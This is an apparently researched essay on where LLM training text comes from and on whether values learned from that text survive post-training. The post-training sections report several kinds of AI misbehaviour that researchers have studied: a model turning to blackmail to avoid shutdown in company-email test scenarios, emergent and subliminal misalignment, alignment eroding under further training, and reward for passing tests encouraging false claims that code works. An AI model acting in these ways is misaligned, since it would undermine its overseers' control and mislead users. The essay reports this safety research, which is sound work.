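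A culture that passes on its stories and legal customs by speech has even less presence. It gets into a corpus mainly through descriptions by outsiders such as missionaries, anthropologists and tourists, and these descriptions include the outsiders' judgements. Languages with plenty of text also have gaps. Persian has an open corpus of 72.9 billion tokens, but Mortazavi and colleagues point out that news, blogs and web pages can dominate such collections, while private dialogue, clinical notes and regional usage stay scarce. A model trained on such a collection learns much less about how Iranians talk to a doctor than about how they write for the public.

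Web addresses roughly show which countries pages come from. In 2026, 29.7% of the pages Common Crawl collected had a European country ending such as .de or .fr, 8.9% an Asian one, 3.0% a South American one and 0.6% an African one, up from 0.03% in 2009. Germany's ending alone accounted for 4.4%, seven times the share of all African endings. Another 45% of pages had addresses ending in .com or .net and can't be placed this way. North America appears to have only 1.6% because most American sites use .com. African sites use it too, so 0.6% understates African writing by an unknown amount.

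### How filters choose among writers

After a page is crawled, software decides whether it is good enough to keep. The earliest well-known audit of such software covered C4, a corpus that Google built from a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. One rule dropped any page that contained a word from a list of obscene and sexual terms. Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, used a classifier to guess each page's dialect and found that the rule had removed 42% of pages in African American English, 32% in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% in White-aligned English. The gap is too large for classification errors to explain. The audit also found that about half the pages were hosted in the United States, while India hosted only 3.4% as many as the US.

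Developers have largely moved from word lists to quality classifiers like the one used for Olmo 3. The word "quality" can be misleading, because the score measures how closely a page resembles the examples the developer picked as good.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examines whose writing appears in web crawls. Crawled pages seldom include much information about their authors, so the researchers collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where authors describe themselves, from 24 Common Crawl snapshots. They paired each "about" page with another page from the same site and used software to extract the author's occupation, interests and location. About three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Among the individuals, people in arts, design, sport and media were the largest occupational group, and the United States and the United Kingdom were the most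 common countries.

The researchers rebuilt ten filters from earlier language models and ran the second page of each pair through them. They measured the share of each group's pages that was kept when a filter kept only the top-scoring 10% of all pages, and the share that was removed when it dropped the bottom 10%. If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation, every group would be near 10% in both columns below.

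| Text the filter treats as good | Kept most often in the top 10% | Dropped most often in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books (as for GPT-3) | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, estate agents 24% |
| Reddit-linked pages only | Game developers 43%, game designers 39% | Home inspectors 31%, residential specialists 27% |
| Wikipedia only | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |
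| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |

The pages a quality filter favours depend on the text it uses as examples of good writing. Filters that use Reddit-linked text favour pages by people who make games, and those that use Wikipedia favour pages by people who have Wikipedia articles. Home inspectors' pages do badly in every case, probably because they are mostly advertisements. Lucy and colleagues found that a page's topic generally had a stronger effect on its quality score than the author's region or whether the author was an individual. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower, but the relationship was small, and the wealth of the author's country made no significant difference.

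Nearly all the filters favoured individuals' pages over organisations', even among pages on the same topic. This surprised the researchers, who had expected organisations to do better because they have editors and professional copywriters. A set of simple rules about length, repetition and symbols removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'.

Language detectors produced the clearest geographical bias. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the Eastern Asian pages it removed contained Chinese paragraphs beside the English, and others contained names of people and products that led it to misidentify the language.

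Lucy and colleagues describe an earlier study, led by their co-author Suchin Gururangan, that ran GPT-3's filter on school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate a newspaper as high quality if its school was in a wealthier, better-educated or urban area. This is a cleaner test of social class than comparing occupations, because all the writers were students producing the same kind of publication.

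These filters come from models released between 2019 and 2023, and Lucy and colleagues tested each one alone, whereas developers combine several. Developers have since shifted towards educational text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a large English corpus and a subset that a classifier selected for educational content. The subset holds 1.3 trillion of the full corpus's 15 trillion tokens, according to *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025). A page explaining how morphine works probably has a much better chance of being in that 9% than a daughter's account of her father's last week.

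Apertus's developers filtered by quality only in languages with plenty of text. In 20 large languages, including Polish and Persian, they kept the highest-scoring 10% or 33% of documents. They sampled at random from every other language, including Korean and Swahili, so selection at that step didn't depend on how well a document was judged to be written.

### Sites that refuse, and text that companies buy

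Authors and publishers can also try to keep their work out of the corpora. The standard way is a robots.txt file, in which a website lists the crawlers that should stay away, though compliance is voluntary. Common Crawl says that its crawler obeys these files and tries not to overload servers, and that highly ranked sites are underrepresented in its data.

Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, tracked the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains behind three widely used corpora. In the year to 2024, site owners closed off more than 5% of all tokens in C4, and more than 28% of those from the most actively maintained and important sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, though crawlers can't read legal terms the way they read robots.txt. In July 2025, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default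 for new customers, so a new customer's site can now block them without the owner choosing to.

Blocking AI crawlers can affect a model's values because reputable sites do it more often than misinformation sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of misinformation sites. Suppose a corpus would otherwise contain ten reputable articles for every misleading one. If every block applied to the crawler that collects the corpus, four reputable articles would remain for every 0.91 misleading ones, or about 4.4 to one. The real effect is smaller, because many sites bar one company's crawler and admit others. Quality filters also remove some of the worst pages, though a well-written falsehood may get through.

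Blocking a crawler also doesn't affect text it has already collected, unless the developer chooses to remove it. Pages that Common Crawl copied in 2019 are still in its archive. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) explains that Apertus's developers removed the text of any site that had opted out by January 2025. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without such sites. They found almost no loss of general knowledge, but worse results in specialised fields such as biomedicine, where major publishers had opted out. General test scores would therefore do little to show a developer that a certain kind of author was missing from the training data.

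AI companies can license some of the text that crawler blocks exclude. OpenAI has signed agreements with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the Financial Times and News Corp, and the Wall Street Journal valued the News Corp deal at more than $250 million over five years. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year, and Reddit's users contribute their posts without being asked. Some deals don't cover training and mainly let a chatbot display and cite current articles. Deals that do cover training favour publishers big enough to negotiate. A local newspaper that blocks crawlers and has no contract contributes nothing new.

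AI developers have also moved from taking books to buying them. *The Pile* (2021), an open corpus, included Books3, a collection copied from a private file-sharing site. According to *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023), Books3 held around 200,000 books, most of them from the previous twenty years, and Meta used it to train its first LLaMA model and Bloomberg to train a financial model. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books and later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over them.

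Anthropic bought millions of printed books, many second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that this buying and scanning was lawful. In a Straits Times column, *The human writer is becoming an endangered species*, Chew (2026) says that OpenAI, Meta and Google, like Anthropic, buy and scan books, some of them rare or out of print.

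Scanning books could noticeably change the mix of writers in a corpus. If a company scanned five million books averaging 100,000 tokens, it would have 500 billion tokens, about 8% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. The books would add writers who never had a website, including many who died before the web existed. Publishers chose these writers, mostly in countries with a large book trade, so scanning widens the range of periods more than the range of cultures. The companies have not published how much weight they give this text.

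### How much of the new web do machines write?

Human authors now share the web with language models. The available estimates disagree, partly because they count different things.

| Study | What it counted | Result | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite (2025) | 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl | About half of new articles mostly machine-written from November 2024 | Detector wrongly flags 4.2% of human articles and misses 0.6% of machine ones |
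| Ahrefs (2025) | 900,000 web pages new in April 2025 | 74.2% contain some machine-written text, 2.5% are entirely machine-written | Company's own detector; light editing by a machine can count |
| Liang and colleagues (2025) | Whole collections of documents, by shifts in word frequency | Up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases by late 2024 | Misses text that people have heavily revised |

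Graphite, a marketing firm, published the error rates needed to correct its figure. If its detector flags 50% of articles, wrongly flags 4.2% of the human ones and catches 99.4% of the machine ones, the true machine-written share is (0.50 − 0.042) / (0.994 − 0.042), or about 48%. But Graphite measured the catch rate only on articles it had generated with GPT-4o. The detector could miss more articles written by other models or reworked by a person, which would make 48% too low. The share also depends heavily on the definition. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, found that 74% of pages contained some machine text but under 3% contained nothing else. All three studies are more than a year old, so none measures the web of late 2026.

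None of them measures a finished corpus either. A training corpus goes back many years and includes pages written before chatbots, so its machine-written share is well below that of new pages. Filtering could then raise or lower that share. Removing duplicates won't catch a thousand differently worded articles on the same subject. Olmo 3's quality classifier has chatbot conversations among its examples of good text, so it probably favours fluent machine-written explanations. Developers also add synthetic text on purpose.

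### A narrow set of authors, or a narrow set of developers?

Critics of these corpora argue that people who publish a lot in English, live in rich countries and write about subjects popular on Wikipedia and Reddit supply far more than their share of the text, so models inherit their outlook. The language counts and the audits support the claim that these people are overrepresented. The surveys that compared a model's opinions with those of different countries are consistent with the claim that models inherit their outlook.

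There is also good evidence for the opposing view, that developers' decisions about the mix matter more than who wrote the available text. Academic documents went from 1.5% to 13.6% of the Olmo mix within a year because one team changed its recipe. Arabic made up 1.6% of the data behind GPT-4o's tokenizer, more than twice its share of Common Crawl pages. An English-only filter removes a thousand years of Persian literature, however much of it Iranians have put online. On this view, the home inspectors, the quilters and the writers of African American English were left out because someone chose a word list or a set of examples, and a different choice would bring them back.

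For English, the second view seems stronger. Developers have far more English text than they need, so they can choose almost any mix of authors, and their choices decide whose English a model mostly trains on. They have much less choice for Khmer because so little text exists. Raising Khmer from 0.009% of a corpus to 1% would mean using every Khmer page more than a hundred times, and Olmo 3's developers repeated even their best pages no more than seven times. Unless developers generate or translate text, they have to rely on the few Khmer authors there are.

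Each writer matters more in a language with fewer pages. An essay by a nurse in Phnom Penh would make up about 4,500 times as large a share of Common Crawl's Khmer pages as an American nurse's essay would of its English pages. It probably would not change the model's outlook much, even in Khmer, since an Anthropic assistant's answers to survey questions asked in Russian were not closest to those of Russians.

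## Does what a model learned from text survive post-training?

Whoever fills the corpus, post-training comes next, and it could erase whatever the retired nurse's essay and thousands like it taught the base model.

Researchers disagree about how much post-training erases. Some find that it overwrites the base model's tendencies, often early in the process. Others find that it only masks them, and that the model drifts back after a disturbance such as further training. For example, a corpus may mostly favour telling dying patients the truth, while the developer trains its assistant to leave that to the doctor. If post-training overwrites, the assistant defers to doctors from then on. If models drift back, a hospital that later trains the assistant on its billing records may find it volunteering a prognosis. Both findings could be true of one model, since the drift only starts after a disturbance.

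### A pull towards the larger body of text

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, state the drift-back view most exactly. They call the tendency elasticity and measure it through compression, which is equivalent to prediction. A token that the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and a token it gives one in eight takes three. The compression rate is the stored length divided by the original length. A model compresses text well when it resembles the training text, so the rate on a given collection shows how closely the model still fits it as training continues.

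Their theorem concerns a large collection (the pretraining corpus), a much smaller one (the alignment data that a developer adds in post-training) and a tiny one that disturbs the model afterwards. As the disturbance grows, the model's fit to the other two collections worsens, at rates related by

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are adjusted compression rates on the large and the small collection, l is the size of the disturbance relative to the small collection, and k is the size of the large collection divided by that of the small one. Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If a developer pretrains on 6 trillion tokens and aligns the model with 6 billion (invented figures), k is 1,000. Further training then erodes the alignment roughly a thousand times as fast as it erodes what the model learned from the pretraining corpus. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end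 to end, where the same force acts on both and the softer one stretches further. The larger collection corresponds to the stiffer spring.

The proof treats the model as if it compressed all the collections together, weighting each by its size. Real training processes text in order, and late text can have a large effect for its size, as it did in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. The theorem also assumes that patterns in each collection follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very common patterns and many rare ones. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the main theoretical limitation.

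Their experiments look for two effects. One is resistance, meaning that a model returns towards its pretrained state more easily than it moves away from it. To test this, they trained Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on example answers in three equal steps and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones, and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Going backwards gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. The gap was never more than 0.1, and in the closest case the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. A lower loss could also mean that the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

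Rebound means that the more thoroughly a developer aligns a model, the faster further training can undo the alignment. Ji and colleagues trained two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe conversations, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the largest number of safe conversations started out safest, but their safety declined fastest and they ended up less safe than the others. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had come close to their pretrained state. A similar test with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern. Rebound also grew with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pretraining text, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

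However, the unsafe conversations pushed the models in a definite direction, so this test can't distinguish drifting back from learning something new. The researchers also lacked the resources to check elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to single training examples. It proposes that a model reverts most when an example's answer is far from what the aligned model would have predicted.

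Elasticity would preserve the influence of the corpus as a whole more than that of any one author. It pulls the model towards whatever is common in trillions of tokens, and the nurse's 2,700 tokens add to that pull only if many other people write the same way. It would work against anyone who adds a few million tokens of purpose-made documents at the end of training, because a collection that small also has a weak pull.

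### Example conversations and the stances they set

Measurements of political and moral stances fit the overwriting view better. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) post-trained four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and questioned them at regular intervals during the process. The 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", covered 11 topics and were adapted from prompts by people in 75 countries. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and found 92% agreement.

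They describe each change with two numbers. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability over a training stage. Drift time is the share of the stage before that probability gets close to its highest or lowest value. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, neutral answers on immigration became 38 percentage points more likely (a magnitude of 0.38), and nearly all of that change came in the first 9% of training (a time of 0.09).

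When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, it became 15 points more supportive on immigration but only 1 point more neutral. The datasets lean the same way. Among the examples related to the 11 topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Developers use both sets to teach models to follow instructions, so any change in a model's stance on immigration was a side effect.

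Preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed less. With two popular datasets, the stances mostly stayed where the example conversations had left them. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal, which describes abortion better than climate change. Support rose by 5 to 11 points on abortion, but on climate change it rose by 20 points under one algorithm and 27 under another. They attribute the general stability to the data, because the two answers in a typical pair differ in length, tone or style but take much the same stance, so ranking them teaches the model little about which stance to take.

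To test this explanation, they had a model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the dataset the supportive answer ranked higher, and in the other the opposing one did. On immigration, the smallest Llama model responded very differently to three common algorithms:

- PPO, which penalises a model for straying from its starting point, changed support by 2 points at most. A weaker penalty allowed more drift.
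- SimPO, which stops pushing once the preferred answer leads by a set margin, raised support by 15 points when the ranking favoured it.
- DPO, which adjusts the model relative to its starting point, raised support by 53 points when the ranking favoured it. When the ranking favoured opposition, the model moved only partway, and opposition never became its main stance.

Preference data can change a model's stance if the paired answers clearly differ on it, but it strengthens an existing leaning more easily than it reverses one.

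Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining out of their study. They found that training on WildChat made models more neutral across the topics and training on Alpaca made them more supportive. Ceron and colleagues had found that Olmo 3's stances on eight issues closely matched its corpus in the base model, and still did after training on example conversations. The two findings are compatible because a correlation doesn't change when all issues shift equally. Such a shift can change how readily a model takes a side, while the issues it favours most still depend on the corpus.

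*SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) provides related evidence from commercial models. Researchers at Google DeepMind took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and trained them only on Gemini's usual example conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They compared the results with the released models, which had also gone through stages such as reinforcement learning. The two sets of models behaved very similarly in ethical dilemmas, on harmful requests and in a programming task that left room for cheating. The researchers had expected them to differ, and they limit the claim to Gemini.

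Both versions started from the same pretrained model, so the comparison can't show how much of the behaviour came from the corpus and how much from the conversations. A follow-up from Google DeepMind reports that removing examples with an unwanted trait from the conversations often fails to remove the trait from the model. The traits it examines include negative emotion and blackmail in contrived tests. Such a trait may come from the pretrained model. It may also come from the remaining examples, because a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output shows no sign of it, an effect called subliminal learning.

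### Teaching a model to care about animals

Animal advocates have directly tested whether one of their values survives post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents about animal compassion, written in the style of institutional reports and policy papers. For comparison, they trained another version on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both versions started from a Llama model that Meta had already post-trained, so both could hold a conversation.

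The researchers wrote a test called ANIMA, whose 26 questions cover subjects such as farming, wildlife, research ethics and encounters with unfamiliar species. A language model marks each answer pass or fail on up to 13 points, including whether it suggests cheap ways to reduce harm and whether it puts severe suffering ahead of mild suffering. A model that refuses to discuss animals scores badly. They ran the test 30 times on each model. They then trained both versions further on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

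| Unrelated training examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

Training on unrelated examples shrank a lead of 36 points to 6, and then to a difference that was no longer statistically significant, even though none of those examples argued against compassion. Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out that this contradicts an expectation from earlier work on synthetic documents, that later training changes a behaviour only when the two conflict.

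One weakness of the comparison is that the amounts of relevant text were unequal, 5.12 million tokens against 0.19 million. Another is that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and marked the answers, and nobody has yet checked its marks against those of human experts. Scores were 46.7% with Gemini's documents, 37.3% with Grok 4 Fast's, and 38.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5's. The researchers suggest that Gemini writes better training data, but a judge that gives higher marks to its own phrasing would produce the same pattern.

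Both models had learned compassion in some form, so the final tie shows only that documents lost their advantage over conversations. The document-trained model may still have shown more compassion towards animals than a model given neither kind of training. Both scores also rose between 2,500 and 5,000 examples. Instruction training with no animal content raised a base model's score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%, so the test partly measures skill at answering questions. The animal model also showed more compassion towards people than a model trained on documents about urban density, even though its own documents never mentioned people, and it kept that lead after further instruction training.

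The paper gives two incompatible accounts of whether the advantage lasts. According to its abstract, the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples, while its list of contributions includes gains that "survive subsequent conventional fine-tuning". The 6-point lead after 2,500 examples and the result about people partly support the second account. But the abstract is the better guide, because the model trained on documents had already lost 29 of its 77 points by 2,500 examples.

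In another experiment in the paper, the researchers made two sets of 5,400 documents and trained a base model on each. One set linked concern for animals to AI assistants, and the other promoted animal welfare without mentioning AI. The set about assistants raised compassion scores more, as the persona account predicts. Further training on example conversations then greatly reduced the scores, but reinforcement learning with an AI rating the answers did not.

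### Documents that change what later training teaches

A document can also affect a model by changing what the model learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), the companion project to Anthropic's work on Claude's constitution. They trained base models on synthetic documents discussing a model spec, which is a developer's written description of how its model should behave, and only then on example conversations.

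The simplest experiment uses conversations that express cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from a liking for affordable things, from a liking for American things, or just from taste in cheese. One copy of Llama 3.1 first trained on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to attachment to America. Both then trained on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Models that trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations picked up the values less well.

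For a more serious test, the researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The test used company-email scenarios like the one in which Claude had turned to blackmail.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, misalignment rate | Qwen3-32B, misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 68% | 54% |
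| Conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Training on documents and conversations together worked far better than training on either alone. With 41 million tokens of documents, the models also needed 10 to 60 times less conversation data to reach the same result. After training on documents that gave only the rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its safety rules to justify harm in 20% of cases. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules cut this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules cut it to 12%.

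This is the most hopeful result for people who write about ethics, because an explanation of why someone acts well can shape what a model learns from later examples of good conduct. But the developer wrote both the explanation and the examples to match each other. The documents amounted to about 15,000 essays the length of the nurse's, all about one spec.

### How far bad training spreads

What a model learned from its corpus might also affect how far emergent misalignment spreads. In an experiment by Tice and colleagues, documents about well-behaved AI did not protect against it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a subtler influence. They trained Qwen models on narrow sets of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, and tested whether the resulting model scored worst on the same questions as the pretrained model.

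The pretrained model's scores were often correlated with its scores after bad training, but only weakly. The average correlation was about 0.3, both on 1,414 everyday questions and on 320 questions about harm, so the pretrained model's scores account for about 9% of the variation in later scores between questions. The model's internal activity while reading a question, before any bad training, was more informative and predicted 20% to 50% of that variation. Results from the post-trained model's activity also fell in that range, so they can't separate the influence of the corpus from that of post-training. The same model also scored differently after training on different bad datasets, so its earlier tendencies can't fully determine its later scores.

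In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on an artificial language, which let them vary the pretraining text. Every task in the language has two coherent answers, one labeled aligned and the other misaligned. They changed the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, gave every model the same aligned training, and then taught each one the misaligned answer to one task in one subject area. On the easiest task, the misaligned answer spread to other areas at a rate of 15% to 18% whatever the pretraining mix. On the hardest task, the rate rose with the share of misaligned answers in pretraining, from about 7% to 15%.

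In this model, pretraining influenced the spread most where the model had learned a task poorly. But the labels are arbitrary strings with no moral meaning, so a tendency to pick one over another may not behave like a tendency to deceive.

The same researchers also tried to repair ordinary models with 7 to 14 billion parameters after bad training. Training on good examples from almost any subject brought misbehaviour close to zero. This should have been harder if disturbed models simply reverted to what they learned in pretraining. Askin and colleagues suggest that these models were easy to restore because they had already received extensive safety training. A model may therefore drift back to whatever behaviour its developer trained most firmly, which need not be what it learned from the corpus.

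### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in how much text they used, when they used it and what came afterwards.

| Study | Text that carried the trait | Later training | What happened to the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 5.5 billion tokens throughout pretraining | Ordinary post-training without reinforcement learning | It shrank but remained |
| Hu and colleagues | 92 to 150 million tokens after pretraining | Realistic post-training | Most of it disappeared |
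| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 5 million tokens after Meta's post-training | 5,000 unrelated examples | The lead over conversations disappeared |
| Li and colleagues | 41 million tokens after pretraining | Conversations based on the same principles | It grew |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Documents about the constitution, after pretraining | Reinforcement learning for harmlessness | The lead remained |

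The amount of text is a more likely explanation than the order of training for why Brazilek and Tidmarsh's result differs from that of Tice and colleagues. Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times as many tokens in a model of about the same size, and their effect held through harmless further training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that order explains the difference, since Tice and colleagues added documents before any post-training. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh also started from a base model in their experiment on linking compassion to AI assistants, and training on example conversations still greatly reduced the scores.

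The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues got a stronger result than Hu and colleagues with less text. The direction of later training probably matters more. Later training reinforced the documents in the studies by Li and colleagues and by Kutasov and colleagues, while in the study by Baines and colleagues, a few contrary examples overrode a much larger body of documents. *Value Drifts* fits this pattern, since stances moved when the training answers took a side and mostly stayed the same when they didn't. The animal study is the exception, and it used very little text.

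The effects of timing and model size are harder to judge. Tice and colleagues found opposite timing results for good and bad documents. Ji and colleagues found more rebound in larger models, though only up to 7 billion parameters. None of these researchers ran the same experiment on models ranging from small to commercial ones.

If direction matters this much, the nurse's subject, honesty at the bedside, is a hard one for a writer to have a lasting influence on. Developers care how assistants talk to sick people, so the example conversations probably cover it and compete directly with whatever the model learned from the corpus. An opinion on a subject that developers never think to cover would be more likely to last, if enough people had written about it to give the model a clear tendency.

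### Models with heavy reinforcement learning

None of these experiments reproduces the long reinforcement learning on programming, mathematics and computer tasks that developers now use to finish their strongest models. Bhatia and colleagues used reinforcement learning only with ranked answers, in small models. Kutasov and colleagues used tasks meant to make models harmless. Li and colleagues relied on example conversations, and even there the benefit of documents shrank as training grew. With up to 80,000 conversations that included written-out reasoning, Qwen3 reached a misalignment rate near zero whether or not it had been trained on the documents. Li and colleagues warn that training on documents might add little after heavy training in reasoning, though a test on which both versions score almost perfectly can't measure any remaining difference.

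The Gemini result is the closest to current practice, and it suggests that reinforcement learning leaves a model's conduct largely as the earlier training stages shaped it. But it covers only one company's models, and a small average change doesn't show that a difference between two corpora would survive reinforcement learning. Testing that would require repeating the experiment by Tice and colleagues at commercial scale, with reinforcement learning included.

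Whether a trait survives post-training may depend on the trait. Rewarding a model for passing software tests teaches it nothing about dying patients. But the same reward can favour a model that claims its program works when it doesn't, and a habit of false reassurance learned that way could spread to how the model talks to those patients.

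## Why do some people write for future models, and what is said against it?

No writer can know whether a particular essay's influence will survive post-training, but some write for future models anyway. The best known is Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. In his January 2025 Bloomberg column, *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, he advised anyone who posts online to treat AI systems as part of the audience. Much of his case comes from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, whose argument he had already shared on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?* (2024). These writers give several reasons that rest on different premises, so a person can accept one and reject the rest.

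### Reaching people through the models

Cowen's most practical argument starts with a prediction that people will increasingly take their questions to chatbots instead of search engines. He already uses chatbots at least ten times as often as Google. He adds that the answers depend partly on what people have published, and that a writer who wants to spread an idea should care how many people encounter it, not how many visit the page. If all three premises hold, slightly changing a common answer could spread the idea further than winning a few extra readers.

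Sean Goedecke, who blogs about software engineering, accepts this argument and adds a mechanism in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*. He points out that most people who know the idea in a famous blog post got it from other people's discussions. His example is "glue work", a term Tanya Reilly popularised for the under-rewarded job of keeping a team coordinated. When someone asks GPT-5 about coordination work, it uses the term immediately. Its training data presumably contains Reilly's words a few times and other people's comments on them thousands of times. This fits how developers clean their data, since they remove reposts but keep original replies. The retired nurse would therefore gain more from starting an argument among nurses than from getting her essay copied.

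Scott Alexander also sees value in writing for future models, but expects that value to be temporary. In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, he says that GPT sometimes answers his questions by referring him to his own old posts, and that he would be pleased if it did the same for the next thousand people. But he thinks that in a few years AI systems will review the evidence on a topic as well as he can. That limit applies much less to what only the writer witnessed, such as a nurse's conversations at night with patients who had guessed their prognosis, than to summaries of published research.

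Cowen's second argument, which he labels conjecture, is that writers should try to convince models of the writers' importance. Scholars tend to cite those who cite them, and models learn from human text how people return favours, so a model might give more attention to writers who treat AI well. He suggests future AIs might rank Isaac Asimov above Ray Bradbury because Asimov wrote about AI more obsessively. Goedecke doubts this, comparing it to being nice to Google in the hope of a better search ranking. A model doesn't decide which parts of its training data to draw on, and training adjusts its parameters to predict a flattering sentence in the same way as any other.

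There is one anecdote in support of Cowen's view. In *You Should Write More Online*, Gwern reports that current models have a "Gwern" mentor persona, which tends to appear when a conversation turns to what models are. He cites janus, who traces the persona to Gwern's early and sympathetic descriptions of GPT-3. But Gwern was also among the few people writing seriously on that subject at the time, which would explain the persona without any return of favours.

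### Having one's values counted

Gwern's main argument is that people who publish nothing erase their preferences and goals from future language models. He reasons that models pick up values from text and that early models will help train later ones by generating data for them, so a small difference now could change the eventual outcome. He adds that writing takes little effort and that other people are withdrawing out of fear, which leaves more room for those who stay. In an interview quoted in The American Scholar, he compares writing to "voting on the future of the shoggoth", a nickname for AI taken from a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction.

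The experiments on synthetic documents support the first premise, at least for concentrated text. The second premise is a guess, and Gwern presents it as one ("Who knows how important it will be"). The argument also works only for values that the corpus lacks, because a writer who repeats a common opinion adds almost nothing. Gwern therefore recommends recording tastes that would surprise people who know the writer's social group.

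Dan Kagan-Kans, who wrote the American Scholar essay, offers a reason to write for AI that doesn't depend on the size of the effect. People vote because they think it right to state their wishes, even though one ballot hardly ever decides an election, and writing for AI could be justified in the same way. The comparison has a weakness, because everyone has one vote in an election and officials count the votes in public, whereas in a corpus prolific writers count for more than quiet ones, developers repeat some pages and drop others, and anyone with a few thousand dollars can generate hundreds of millions of words.

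### Being remembered, or recreated

Cowen thinks writing for AI is probably a person's best chance of intellectual immortality. Most authors are forgotten, even famous ones, but a model that has learned from someone's writing could tell their great-grandchildren what they thought. He advises people who want this to publish on many subjects and to include what upsets them and what they treasure. Building such a model needs little more than today's technology, although base models imitate individual writers poorly unless the training data includes a lot of their work.

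According to The American Scholar, Gwern thinks a superintelligent AI will learn to simulate individual people from the records they left, even if humanity has died out. Stable character traits would be the easiest to recover, and a writer could shape the copy by writing as the person they would like to be. Writing for this purpose is worthwhile only if such an AI exists and wants to recreate people, the text contains enough to distinguish one person from others, and the copy has a good life.

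Alexander questions whether text can identify a single person, because many different people share a style and a set of opinions. He also mentions Miguel Acevedo, a science-fiction character whose copied mind other people put to work. Kagan-Kans compares the hope of recreation to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is rational because a believer loses little if wrong and gains an infinite reward if right. Someone who writes in the hope of being recreated gives up some time, but living people can enjoy the writing anyway. Still, a tiny chance of an enormous gain isn't enough to justify writing if there is also a tiny chance of enormous harm, such as Acevedo's. Kagan-Kans accepts a reverse wager for anyone who would see recreation as a curse, and concludes that those people must not write at all.

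### Gwern's practical advice

Gwern subtitles his advice on writing for models "Speculation" and says that anything he had written for the models of 2020 would now be hopelessly obsolete. But some of the advice rests on documented practice. The table compares the advice and reasons in *Writing for LLMs So They Listen* with what developers have published about their corpora.

| Advice | Gwern's reason | Basis |
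|---|---|---|
| Publish on open pages that load without a login or heavy scripts, and don't block crawlers | A crawler can't collect the rest | Known practice |
| Avoid long quotations | Duplicate filters may delete the whole essay | Known practice in part: Olmo 3's developers cut the repeated passage, not the page |
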